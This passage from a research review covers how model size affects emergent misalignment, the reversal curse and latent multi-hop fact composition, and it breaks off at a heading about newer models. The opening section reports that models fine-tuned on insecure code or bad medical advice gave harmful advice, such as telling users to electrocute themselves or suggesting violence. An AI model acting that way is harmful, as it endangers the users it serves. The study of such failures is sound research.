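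Most of the evidence on size comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated prompts. In the original experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes, and it then sometimes told users to electrocute themselves or suggested violence as a way to make quick money. It is debatable whether this counts as inferring a pattern. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists competing explanations, including that training strengthens a harmful persona the model already had, that the model picks up the intent behind the data, and that the training process itself is responsible.

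In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested GPT-4o and 12 open models from four families, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and had both complete 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The gap is the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's, so a positive gap means the insecure code made the model less aligned. They did two runs for each open model, and the table lists the five with a statistically significant gap in at least one run.

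| Model | Parameters | Gap, first run | Gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The other seven models, with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, showed no significant effect in either run. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and gap was 0.67, mostly because of the models above 200 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest a threshold around that size, since the only two open models with significant gaps in both runs were larger than that. But Llama-3.1-70B had a bigger average gap than Qwen3-235B, so the threshold partly reflects how much each model's results differed between runs.

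Post-training is another complication. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which has had no post-training, had about half the gap of DeepSeek-V3.1, which is the same size. In general, models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more.

The number of training steps also affects misalignment. After 8 of about 40 steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task without becoming significantly more misaligned, and the misalignment appeared only with further training. Larger models may learn the task sooner and then spend more of a fixed schedule overtraining. If so, part of the trend with model size comes from the schedule.

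When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced the code with reckless medical advice, all 12 models they trained became more misaligned, and the correlation with model size rose to 0.90. This is less clearly a case of inferring something new, because the test prompts on harm and safety overlap with the medical training data.

Results from smaller models point in different directions. Chua and colleagues studied reasoning models and found misalignment in about 42% of cases for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 after medical training, compared with 0–9% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Training the larger model on insecure code had no such effect. Dickson and colleagues compared models from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and found less misalignment in the larger ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Combining these figures into one trend would be a mistake because, as Domingues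 and colleagues point out, misalignment rates depend on the test questions, the model that judges the answers and the cut-off for a bad answer. They also note that the rates can rise because fine-tuning has made a model less capable.

Few of these trends come from testing many sizes of one model family. The Llama 3 comparison on parity and the Qwen3 comparison on medical advice each stay within one family, but each covers only two sizes, and the larger model does clearly better only in the Qwen3 comparison. The correlations of 0.67 and 0.90 mix models from four or more families, and the two largest models in the first correlation are versions of the same DeepSeek model. The comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 is between model generations.

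## Recalling a fact in the direction opposite to how it was learned

A model that can work out from thousands of distances that City 50337 is Paris may still be unable to reverse a single sentence it was trained on. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues found this failure, called the reversal curse, at every model size they tested. Newer models answer many reverse questions about real people and places, though less reliably than direct ones. Researchers disagree about whether the remaining failures occur because the model never stored the fact in reverse or because it stored the fact but can't retrieve it in that direction.

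### The invented celebrities

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about celebrities invented by GPT-4. Thirty facts put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Another thirty put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". A third set of thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to show the model that such facts hold both ways. Each fact came in 30 wordings, because models in the chatbot experiments had succeeded only when trained on paraphrases. The researchers then tested the model on the first two sets in both directions, with new wordings.

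When the question followed the training order, the 175-billion-parameter model produced the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50.0% of the time. Part of the gap is because descriptions are harder to reproduce word for word. When the question reversed the training order, the model's accuracy was 0.1% for names and 0.0% for descriptions. Picking one of the thirty names at random would be right 3.3% of the time.

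A model can score zero and still have learned a weak association, as the smaller chatbot models may have done for antonyms. Berglund and colleagues therefore also compared the log-probability that a model gave to the correct name after its description with the log-probability it gave to a random wrong name. They fine-tuned each size of GPT-3 three times.

| Parameters | Correct name's log-probability minus a random name's (average of three runs) |
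|---|---|
| 0.35 billion | −0.52 |
| 1.3 billion | −0.57 |
| 6.7 billion | −0.77 |
| 175 billion | −0.20 |

A model that had learned anything about the reverse direction would give the correct name a higher log-probability than a random name. None of the 12 runs showed a statistically significant difference, and in 11 of them the correct name was slightly less likely than the random one. Log-probabilities had revealed small effects of training statements in all four of these GPT-3 models in the teacher experiments, but they revealed none here.

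More data of the same kind did not help. The smallest model still scored 0.0% in reverse after training on 40,000 documents, about eleven times as many as in the main experiment. In a related test, Berglund and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters on instructions for answering particular questions, such as to answer "Charlotte's Web" when asked about a favourite childhood book. When the instruction put the question before the answer, the models followed it more than 80% of the time. When it put the answer first, they followed it less than 7% of the time, a rate the researchers attributed to chance.

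Weak in-context skill cannot explain these results. With the statement in the prompt, the smallest GPT-3 model reversed at least 97% of the facts and the three larger ones reversed all of them. The chatbot scores had to be corrected for in-context skill, which grew with model size, but here even the smallest model's skill was close to perfect.

The failure also occurs in models trained from scratch, so it is not a side effect of fine-tuning on invented facts. In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained such models on synthetic data and tested inverse search, in which the model must name the person who has a given attribute. The models had stored the facts perfectly and could state a person's attributes, but their inverse search accuracy was virtually 0% whatever the prompt. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that neither more training nor a larger model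 would have helped, and that GPT-4 had the same weakness.

### Tom Cruise's mother

Berglund and colleagues also looked for the reversal curse in facts from pretraining. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. GPT-4 could name a parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Then they gave it each parent's name and asked for a child. GPT-4 named the celebrity for 33% of the pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success.

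The 79% and the 33% are shares of different totals, though people often quote them side by side. The 33% covers only pairs whose forward question GPT-4 had already answered correctly. Its forward score on those pairs is therefore 100%, which makes the gap between the two directions 67 points rather than 46.

GPT-4 might have withheld some names because OpenAI had trained it not to reveal information about individuals. Berglund and colleagues therefore tested Llama-1 base models, which have had no such training, and found that they were also much better at naming the parent than the child. The test still cannot show that the models failed to reverse a fact, because nobody outside the companies knows which sentences the models were trained on. The likely explanation is that many pages about Tom Cruise name his mother, while few texts start with Mary Lee Pfeiffer and then name her son.

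### Separating stored facts from facts a model can recall

The most detailed evidence on newer models comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), in which Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. When a model answers wrongly, the fact may be missing from its weights (an empty shelf), or the model may store the fact but fail to recall it (a lost key). The researchers wanted to tell these cases apart without looking inside the network, since the weights of most frontier models are not public.

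The researchers compared two kinds of prompt. One fact they tested was that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. To test whether the model had stored this fact, they gave it the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and asked it to continue. They also tried the same passage with a question at the end. These prompts resemble the text the model probably trained on, so they give it the best chance of producing the name.

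To test recall, the researchers removed the passage and asked four questions. Two direct questions, worded differently, asked for the bassist. Two reverse questions gave Paterson's name and asked for the band. The direct questions follow the order of the article, which names the band before the bassist.

The model answered each question eight times, and another model marked the answers. The grade for a question is:

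grade = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A fact counts as stored if the grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two storage prompts, and as known if the grade is above 0.5 on all four recall questions. The storage test is less strict because one success in a helpful context is enough to show that the fact is in the weights, while knowing a fact should not depend on how someone asks about it. Calderon and colleagues ran the recall questions with and without thinking, their word for any reasoning a model generates before its answer. They always tested storage without thinking, so that a model could not pass by deducing the answer.

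The table gives the results for nine of the models, as percentages of all facts.

| Model | Stored | Stored and recalled immediately | Stored and recalled only with thinking | Stored but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2 | 73.2 | 12.6 | 11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5 | 66.4 | 13.0 | 18.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1 | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 |
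| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.8 | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83.8 | 41.1 | 14.6 | 28.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third without thinking and 11–12% even with thinking. For most of the strongest models, then, the typical error on these questions involved a fact the model had stored.

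Users would get correct answers more often than these figures suggest, because a model must answer all four questions correctly to pass. A model that answers both direct questions and one reverse question correctly still fails. The facts come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in pretraining, so models would probably store a smaller share of facts from less prominent sources.

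Newer models were not always better at immediate recall. OpenAI's scores fell from 65.7% for GPT-4.1 to 61.6% for GPT-5 and 56.6% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI designed the two later models to think before answering, so switching thinking off may put them at a disadvantage. Google's Pro models improved from 66.4% to 72.2%.

### Thinking and recall

In the models that developers had trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the model could not recall immediately. For GPT-5, it recovered 21.5 of 33.7 percentage points, or 64%. This is surprising because each question asks for a single fact and needs no chain of deductions.

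Calderon and colleagues favour the explanation that thinking helps a model reach facts it has already stored, for example by bringing up related details first. They also considered two others. Thinking might only make the answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right, but that would not make a model more consistent, and the models trained to think did become more consistent. Thinking might also let a model deduce the answer from other facts. That should work whether or not the model had stored the fact in question, but thinking recovered at most 20% of the facts that had failed the storage test.

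The evidence is weaker for models without reasoning training. When prompted to write out their reasoning, Google's open Gemma 3 models more often got at least one answer right but became less consistent, as would happen if their answers became more varied. This suggests that the benefit depends on reasoning training, although the models with and without it also differ in size and data.

### Direct and reverse questions

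All of the 13 models except Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled fewer facts when the question reversed the order of the source text. GPT-5 could answer both direct questions for 82.9% of stored facts and both reverse questions for 74%, a gap of about 9 points. Thinking added 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which cut the gap to 2 points. It also narrowed the gap in most other proprietary models, but not in the Gemma 3 family.

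Reverse questions were still substantially harder when the researchers repeated the analysis on all facts, stored or not. They ran this check because both storage prompts ask for the same answer as the direct questions, which could favour that direction. The pattern also held when they compared only answers of one type, such as people or places. Wording made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests, so awkward phrasing is unlikely to explain why the reverse questions were harder.

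When smaller models failed on a fact, they mostly got both directions wrong. As models grew, the share of failures that involved only the reverse question rose to 40–50%. Direct recall apparently improves before reverse recall.

The gap disappeared when the questions were multiple choice, with three plausible wrong answers each. Reverse questions were then easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have stored the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

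### The Gemma 3 size sweep

Gemma 3 comes in sizes from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, so it is the closest thing in the study to a size sweep. The table shows immediate answers only. The last column is the number of facts the model recalled divided by the number it had stored.

| Parameters | Stored | Recalled immediately | Stored but not recalled immediately | Recalled, as a share of stored |
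|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 14% | 1% | 13% | 6% |
| 4 billion | 43% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| 12 billion | 64% | 24% | 40% | 37% |
| 27 billion | 76% | 36% | 40% | 47% |

Calderon and colleagues emphasise the fourth column, the share of facts that a model had stored but could not immediately recall. This share rose from 13% in the smallest model to 40% in the 27-billion-parameter model, although the larger model had stored far more. They conclude that scaling increased what the models stored but did not necessarily improve what they could access.

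The fourth column grows partly because a model that stores more facts has more that it can fail to recall. The last column shows that the share of stored facts the model could recall rose with each increase in size. Between 12 billion and 27 billion parameters, storage and immediate recall both rose by about 12.6 points. Over the whole range, however, storage rose by 62 points and immediate recall by only 35.

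Two biases affect the last column in opposite directions. Small models store mostly well-known facts, which are easier to recall, so the improvement on comparable facts was probably larger than the table shows. But a small model may pass a storage test by guessing from the surrounding passage and then fail without the passage, which would make its recall look worse than it is. The table does not separate direct from reverse questions. When Calderon and colleagues scored them separately, all four Gemma 3 models, including the one with 27 billion parameters, recalled fewer facts in reverse.

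### Whether the reverse direction is stored

The multiple-choice result is the best evidence that models store facts in both directions, but a model that stores them in only one direction could also do well on these questions. Suppose the question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed, and Love and Money is one of the four options. Because the band's name is in the prompt, the model can use the direction it learned, recalling the band's bassist and checking whether his name matches the one in the question.

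The same reasoning applies to thinking. A model that writes out a few Scottish bands from the 1980s has produced its own list of options, which it can check in the direction it learned. The storage test measures only whether the model can give the second item when shown the first, so a result of 98% stored shows that the forward direction is in the weights, but not whether the reverse is.

There are good reasons to expect models to store facts in only one direction. Evidence from networks' internals suggests that part of each layer works like a table of keys and values, in which the key "Tom Cruise's mother" retrieves the value "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". As *DiffER* (2026) describes it, retrieving the value does not bring back the key. Berglund and colleagues suggested that training could produce this because the update from "A is B" depends on how well the model predicted B after A. Changing the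 model's representation of B to point back to A would also be useful, but the update does not optimise for that.

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, made this precise for a transformer with one layer. Let Y(A, B) stand for how strongly seeing the word B supports predicting the word A. The contribution of B to the score for A is then:

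contribution = (attention paid to B) × Y(A, B)

Training to predict the next word in "A is B" raises Y(B, A), the support that A gives to B. Answering the reverse question depends on Y(A, B), a different number. Earlier theoretical work proved that, in a similar one-layer model, next-word training can bring the forward probability close to one while the reverse probability stays no better than a random guess.

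Jeon and colleagues offer an explanation for why masked diffusion models suffer less from the reversal curse. These models learn by filling in words hidden anywhere in a text, so they sometimes have to recover A from "[blank] is B", which raises Y(A, B). The reverse question, "B is [blank]", puts the words in a different order, but in common designs position affects only the attention and leaves Y(A, B) unchanged, so what the model learns from the first sentence can help with the second. Their proof covers one layer and relies on assumptions about attention, though they also found evidence consistent with it in two large diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream.

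Other comparisons also suggest that the training objective affects reversal. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model family trained with a different objective from Llama's, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

If a different training objective removes the reversal curse, the model may have formed a single representation of each fact that works in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* and found little sign of such a representation. They compared ordinary next-word training with two methods that hide words and train the model to recover them. One was the standard method for BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, and the other was an adaptation for the 4-billion-parameter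 Gemma 3. Most training facts appeared in both directions, and they tested reversal on a held-out group that appeared only forwards.

Ordinary training scored near 0% on Berglund's invented celebrities, while the two methods scored 86.4% for BERT and 45.0% for Gemma. Coda-Forno and colleagues then repeated the training without ever hiding the first item of a fact, so the model never had to predict it. Reversal accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run this check. The models apparently learned to recall the first item from the second only if training had required them to predict the first.

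Coda-Forno and colleagues also examined the network's internal state while it answered each question. A fact and its reverse produced states that were far apart. They then checked whether the step from one state to the other was consistent across facts, as it might be if the network had learned a general operation for reversing them. In Gemma, a simple classifier could not distinguish these steps from steps between unrelated facts. In BERT, it mostly confused reversals with other facts about the same subject. They conclude that the model stores the two directions separately. The test would miss a more complicated link between them, and both models are small.

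In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed that next-word training can teach reversal without any reversed facts. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented couples. The training data contained forward facts, such as "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", and statements that give no new information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". When given a husband's name, the model then correctly named his wife about 50% of the time, compared with zero after training on the forward facts alone.

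The idea is that the model learns to treat "Bob" and "Alice's husband" alike, so what it learns about the wife of one carries over to the other. The result is fragile. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers but 10% for three-token names like Catalina, and simpler statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work. The training data that worked also makes the model produce Alice's name as an answer, which Coda-Forno and colleagues found necessary. Still, changing only the training data made a model with 1 billion parameters reverse about half of the facts, so its size had not been the obstacle.

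The two accounts of the reversal curse probably apply to different facts. When a model has seen a fact in only one order during training, the evidence suggests that it doesn't store the reverse, because Berglund and colleagues found no trace of it even in the log-probabilities. When a model has seen a fact in both orders but rarely in reverse, it may store the reverse weakly and recall it only with a helpful prompt or some thinking. Calderon and colleagues studied natural facts, which probably include both kinds, and their tests cannot tell them apart.

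### How more text can hide the failure

A model that has read "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" does not need to reverse a fact to name her son. Berglund and colleagues pointed out that large training sets state useful facts many times and in different orders, which could mask the reversal curse. Suppose that one in 20 mentions of a certain kind of fact is in the reverse order, independently of the others. A fact with two mentions then has a 10% chance of appearing in reverse at least once. With 10 mentions the chance is 40%, and with 100 it is over 99%. A model may need several reversed mentions to learn the answer, but the chance of seeing enough of them would still rise with the number of mentions.

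A model trained on more text would therefore answer more reverse questions even if it were no better at reversing facts. Larger models usually train on more text, so reverse accuracy can rise with size for this reason alone. This also explains how the reversal curse can be complete for invented people but only partial for natural facts. GPT-4 answered 33% of reverse questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 74%, but the difference does not measure progress because the questions were different. GPT-4 was asked about celebrities' parents, who seldom have their own articles, and GPT-5 was asked about Wikipedia facts that it had demonstrably stored.

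Training on more text does not entirely remove the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, attribute its persistence after trillions of training tokens to Zipf's law, under which a few items account for most mentions and a great many are each mentioned rarely. However large the collection, some facts will appear only a few times and in only one order. To address this, they trained models on every text twice, once as written and once with the words in reverse order, keeping chosen strings such as names intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computing.

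The invented celebrities are still the better test of whether scale helps a model reverse a fact, because the researchers control the order in which the model sees it. The largest model in that test's size sweep was GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested a Gemma 3 model, which is much newer but small, and it also scored near zero with ordinary next-word training.

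## Combining two remembered facts: what comparisons by model size found

Unlike reversing a fact, which takes one lookup in an unfamiliar direction, answering a two-hop question takes two lookups in the usual direction. A model that answers immediately must do both in one forward pass. Studies of models released up to 2024 found that larger models were much better at recalling single facts but only slightly better at combining them.

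### The path through the layers

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced the two lookups in six open models, using prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. To see what a state contained, the researchers copied it into a second prompt, which listed a few names with short descriptions and ended with a placeholder. If the model then wrote "John Lennon" and described him, the copied state must have identified Lennon.

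When models answered correctly, the hidden state at the word "Imagine" usually came to identify the bridge entity, Lennon, in the early layers. In the middle layers, information about him moved to the last word of the prompt, and the hidden state there then came to identify Yoko Ono. The table shows the average layer at which the researchers could first read each name, for correctly answered questions.

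| Model | Layers | Bridge entity first readable | Answer first readable | Failures that back-patching could repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 56–66% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 41–42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 39–47% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 62–63% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 32–36% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 57–58% |

The last column shows a test of Balesni and colleagues' explanation for failures, that the second fact may sit in layers the computation has already passed. Biran and colleagues took questions whose two facts the model could state separately but not combine. They copied a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model a second pass through the earlier layers. This back-patching could repair between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and on which word's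 hidden state they copied.

These figures are upper limits, because a repair counted if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and the researchers needed the answer to know which pair had worked. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs and an 80-layer model has 3,160, so part of Llama 3 70B's lead over the 8B model may come from having more pairs to try.

If models fail because they identify the bridge too late, the bridge should appear in later layers when they fail than when they succeed. It did in four of the six models, most clearly in Llama 3 8B (layer 11.9 in failures, 8.9 in successes), but in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier in failures. The bridge was also readable in 41–78% of failures, about as often as in successes, so a model can identify Lennon and still not name his wife. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) says earlier research found the same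 pattern, with later layers often not using a bridge entity that the model had correctly retrieved.

### Whether larger models use their extra layers

If each hop needs its own layers, a network's depth limits the number of hops it can do in one pass. Larger models usually have more layers, although depth grows more slowly than the parameter count. Llama 3 70B, for example, has about nine times as many parameters as the 8B model but only 2.5 times as many layers. Those extra layers should still give the larger model more room for a second lookup.

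The larger model seems to need more layers for the first lookup. The bridge first became readable 28% of the way through Llama 3 8B and 34% of the way through Llama 3 70B. If both models had needed the same number of layers, the bridge would have appeared about 11% of the way through the larger one. The averages come from different questions for each model, so this comparison is rough.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) provides more direct evidence. When the researchers skipped a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, the model's processing of later tokens barely changed. Those layers seemed mostly to refine the prediction of the next token. The model did not use more of its depth on questions with more hops. They also fitted linear maps between the layers of a smaller Qwen model and those of a larger one, and found that layers at the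 same relative depth matched best. They concluded that deeper models spread the same kind of computation over more layers. However, most of these experiments used ten arithmetic word problems, and the researchers describe their layer-by-layer evidence as less clear for two-hop questions than for arithmetic.

*The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that deeper models are better at combining familiar parts in new ways, even after correcting for their better overall language modelling. But most of the benefit came from the first few layers, and on several tests it soon levelled off.

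The location of facts cannot be the only obstacle either. The models in *Physics of Language Models* could barely do two-hop reasoning even with every fact in the prompt, and changing the wording, answer format or network design did not make them reliable.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

Biran and colleagues studied only two-hop questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same copying technique to questions with up to four hops, using Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters. With two hops, the bridge appeared before the answer, as in the earlier work. With longer chains, the order could reverse. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer was readable at the end of the prompt from layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity was not readable at the question's subject until layer 5.6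 on average. This would not happen if the model worked strictly one hop at a time.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the early layers bring up many entities related to the question at once, and that later layers select the answer from them. To test whether the early layers' activity affects the answer, they disrupted it at the end of the prompt. This considerably lowered GPT-J's probability of answering correctly, especially on longer chains, but had a much weaker effect on Llama 3.

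An answer that appears this early could also be a guess. A question about an official language has few likely answers, and a model may favour the right one before it has worked out the country. Liu and colleagues think that models take a shortcut when they use this early signal directly. They checked that the models knew each fact in a chain, but that does not rule out shortcuts. Their results therefore cast doubt on the idea that models work through longer chains strictly hop by hop, but do not show that models combine the facts in some other order. The results also make depth a less reliable guide to the number of hops, since a model that answers a four-hop question correctly may not have done four successive lookups.

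### Measuring each hop separately

In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2023), Ofir Press and colleagues compared GPT-3 models of different sizes and found that performance improved faster with size on single facts than on two-hop questions, so the compositionality gap did not shrink. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues found a possible reason by looking inside Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 kinds, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

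To test the first hop, they took the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it into probabilities for the next token, as the network does after its last layer. They measured how strongly the model recalled Stevie Wonder by the log-probability of the first token of his name. They then changed the prompt so that it no longer described him, either by naming another song ("Thriller") or by changing the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). They counted a higher score for the original wording as evidence of the first hop. By chance, that would happen for half of the prompts.

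For the second hop, they pushed the hidden state slightly in the direction that strengthened the recall of Stevie Wonder. If the model uses the bridge entity, its prediction should move closer to the one it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They measured the similarity of the two predictions as:

consistency = ½ × Σ (p₁ log p₂ + p₂ log p₁)

p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of a given next token after the one-hop and two-hop prompts, and the sum is over every token in the vocabulary. The test works even if the model is wrong about who the mother is, because it compares the model's predictions only with each other. Chance is again 50%. The table shows the share of prompts with evidence for each hop, at the layer where that share was highest.

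| Evidence | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, compared with another song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, compared with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Evidence that models performed the first hop, such as identifying a song's singer, grew with model size, but evidence for the second hop did not. The first hop is ordinary recall, which improves with size anyway. The share of prompts with evidence for both hops, which would be 25% by chance, rose from 38% in the smallest model to 43% in the largest in tests that changed the relation, but did not rise in tests that changed the song.

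The average combines question types with very different results. When the prompt identified a country by its national anthem and asked for its president, the second-hop figure was at least 82% at every model size. But the number of question types above 80% fell from ten in the smallest model to five in the largest.

This test measures how often the push helps but not how much, so a slight effect counts as much as one that determines the answer. It also examines one layer at a time, so it may miss some of the reasoning, as Yang and colleagues note. The flat second-hop result is evidence against a large benefit from size, but the result would also be flat if the second hop grew stronger in larger models without becoming more frequent.

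### Excluding shortcuts

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) searched a large public training set to see how open Press and colleagues' earlier questions were to shortcuts. For 85% of the questions, the subject and answer appeared together in at least one document. This was true of every question about the capital of a celebrity's country, and of 88% of questions about who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in a celebrity's birth year, the type of question Evans asked about Taylor Swift. Appearing in the same document does not prove that a model learned the link, since one long document may mention thousands of names.

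They then built a set of questions designed to exclude shortcuts, called SOCRATES:

- They dropped questions whose subject and answer had another direct link, for example when a person was born in the country that is the answer.
- They dropped questions whose bridge was easy to guess from a name, as with the country where the University of Washington is located. To find these, they asked two language models to guess countries from names alone.
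- They searched about 4.8 billion documents from public training sets and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared in the same document.

This left 7,232 two-hop questions. During testing, they also discarded any question that a model answered correctly when the prompt said "the person" instead of giving a name, because the model could have guessed the most common answer. They also discarded answers in which the model wrote the bridge entity first. A similar set of questions without these precautions gave composition rates about three times as high.

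The training data for most of the models is not public, so the search could only approximate what each model had read. For one group of questions, the researchers repeated the check with Google Search and removed every question whose subject and answer appeared together on any indexed page. This lowered the composition rate by only about 3% in relative terms.

### Countries and years

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models on SOCRATES. The highest immediate-answer composition rates were 8.4% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 7.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But these averages depend almost entirely on one kind of question. When the bridge was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, GPT-4o combined the facts 84.5% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82.6%. When the bridge was a year, GPT-4o's rate was 5.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 6.7%.

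About 96% of the questions in SOCRATES have a year as the bridge, and only 166 have a country, because the document search removed most of the country questions. If the two types had been weighted equally, GPT-4o would have scored about 45%. A low overall score therefore mostly means that models are bad at combining facts through years.

The researchers speculate, but did not test, that pretraining text more often combines facts about countries, which would train models to chain them. In Mistral 7B, a small open model, they found that the hidden state identified the bridge more often when it was a country than when it was a year. This suggests that the first hop is at least part of the problem on year questions, even though the models can state the year when asked directly.

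Writing out the reasoning removed most of the difference. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o's composition rate was 92.8%, and the rates for countries and years were much closer together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's remaining errors came almost entirely from writing down the wrong bridge entity. Asking Claude to think step by step without writing anything did not help; its rate was 6.1%.

### How much size helps

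The composition rate is measured on different questions for each model, which can hide a gain from size. In an invented example, a small model knows both facts for 1,000 questions about famous people and combines them 40% of the time. A larger model knows the facts for those questions and another 1,000 about obscure people. If it combines 50% of the famous pairs and 30% of the obscure ones, its rate is also 40%, although it does better on the questions both models could attempt. This may have affected the flat gap that Press and colleagues found. Shortcuts could have had the opposite effect, making the larger models look better at combining facts than they were.

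In four model families, Yang and colleagues avoided the first problem by comparing models only on questions whose facts all of them knew. GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4 points. Larger models also did better in the Mistral family, with 12 to 123 billion parameters, and in Qwen 2.5, with 32 and 72 billion. Size made a far greater difference when the models could write out their reasoning. The researchers concluded that adding parameters does little to improve immediate answers.

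The gains are small in percentage points, but they start from a very low base. If GPT-4o got about 8% of the shared questions right, close to its overall rate, then GPT-4o mini got only about 1%. The bridge was probably a year in most of the shared questions, so this comparison shows little about how size affects easier types of question. The larger models in each family may also have been trained better.

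The evidence fits slow improvement with model size better than a failure that scaling cannot fix. Composition rates above 80% on country questions are hard to reconcile with a fixed limit of the architecture. Even a small model can sometimes combine facts it has never seen together. The developers of OLMo 7B released its training text and 557 snapshots from pretraining. Yang and colleagues used these to find 110 questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in training and whose two facts the model learned at some point. The model answered 13 of these correctly at some stage, and in 12 of those cases it did so only after learning both facts.

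Still, model size seems to matter less than other differences between models. From the counts Liu and colleagues report, the composition rate on two-hop questions works out to 44% for GPT-J (2021) and 59% for Llama 3 8B (2024). The two models are similar in size, so most of that gain probably came from differences in training. Part of it may also come from shortcuts, which this test did not rule out and which a model trained on more text would have had more chances to learn.

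## Combining remembered facts: what newer models can do and how far they get

Models from 2024 rarely combined two facts in an immediate answer when the facts were linked by a year. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested newer models on questions whose intermediate answers are numbers. They did much better on two-hop and three-hop questions, but none could handle four hops. Later results suggest that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, gets further.

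### Chains that run through numbers

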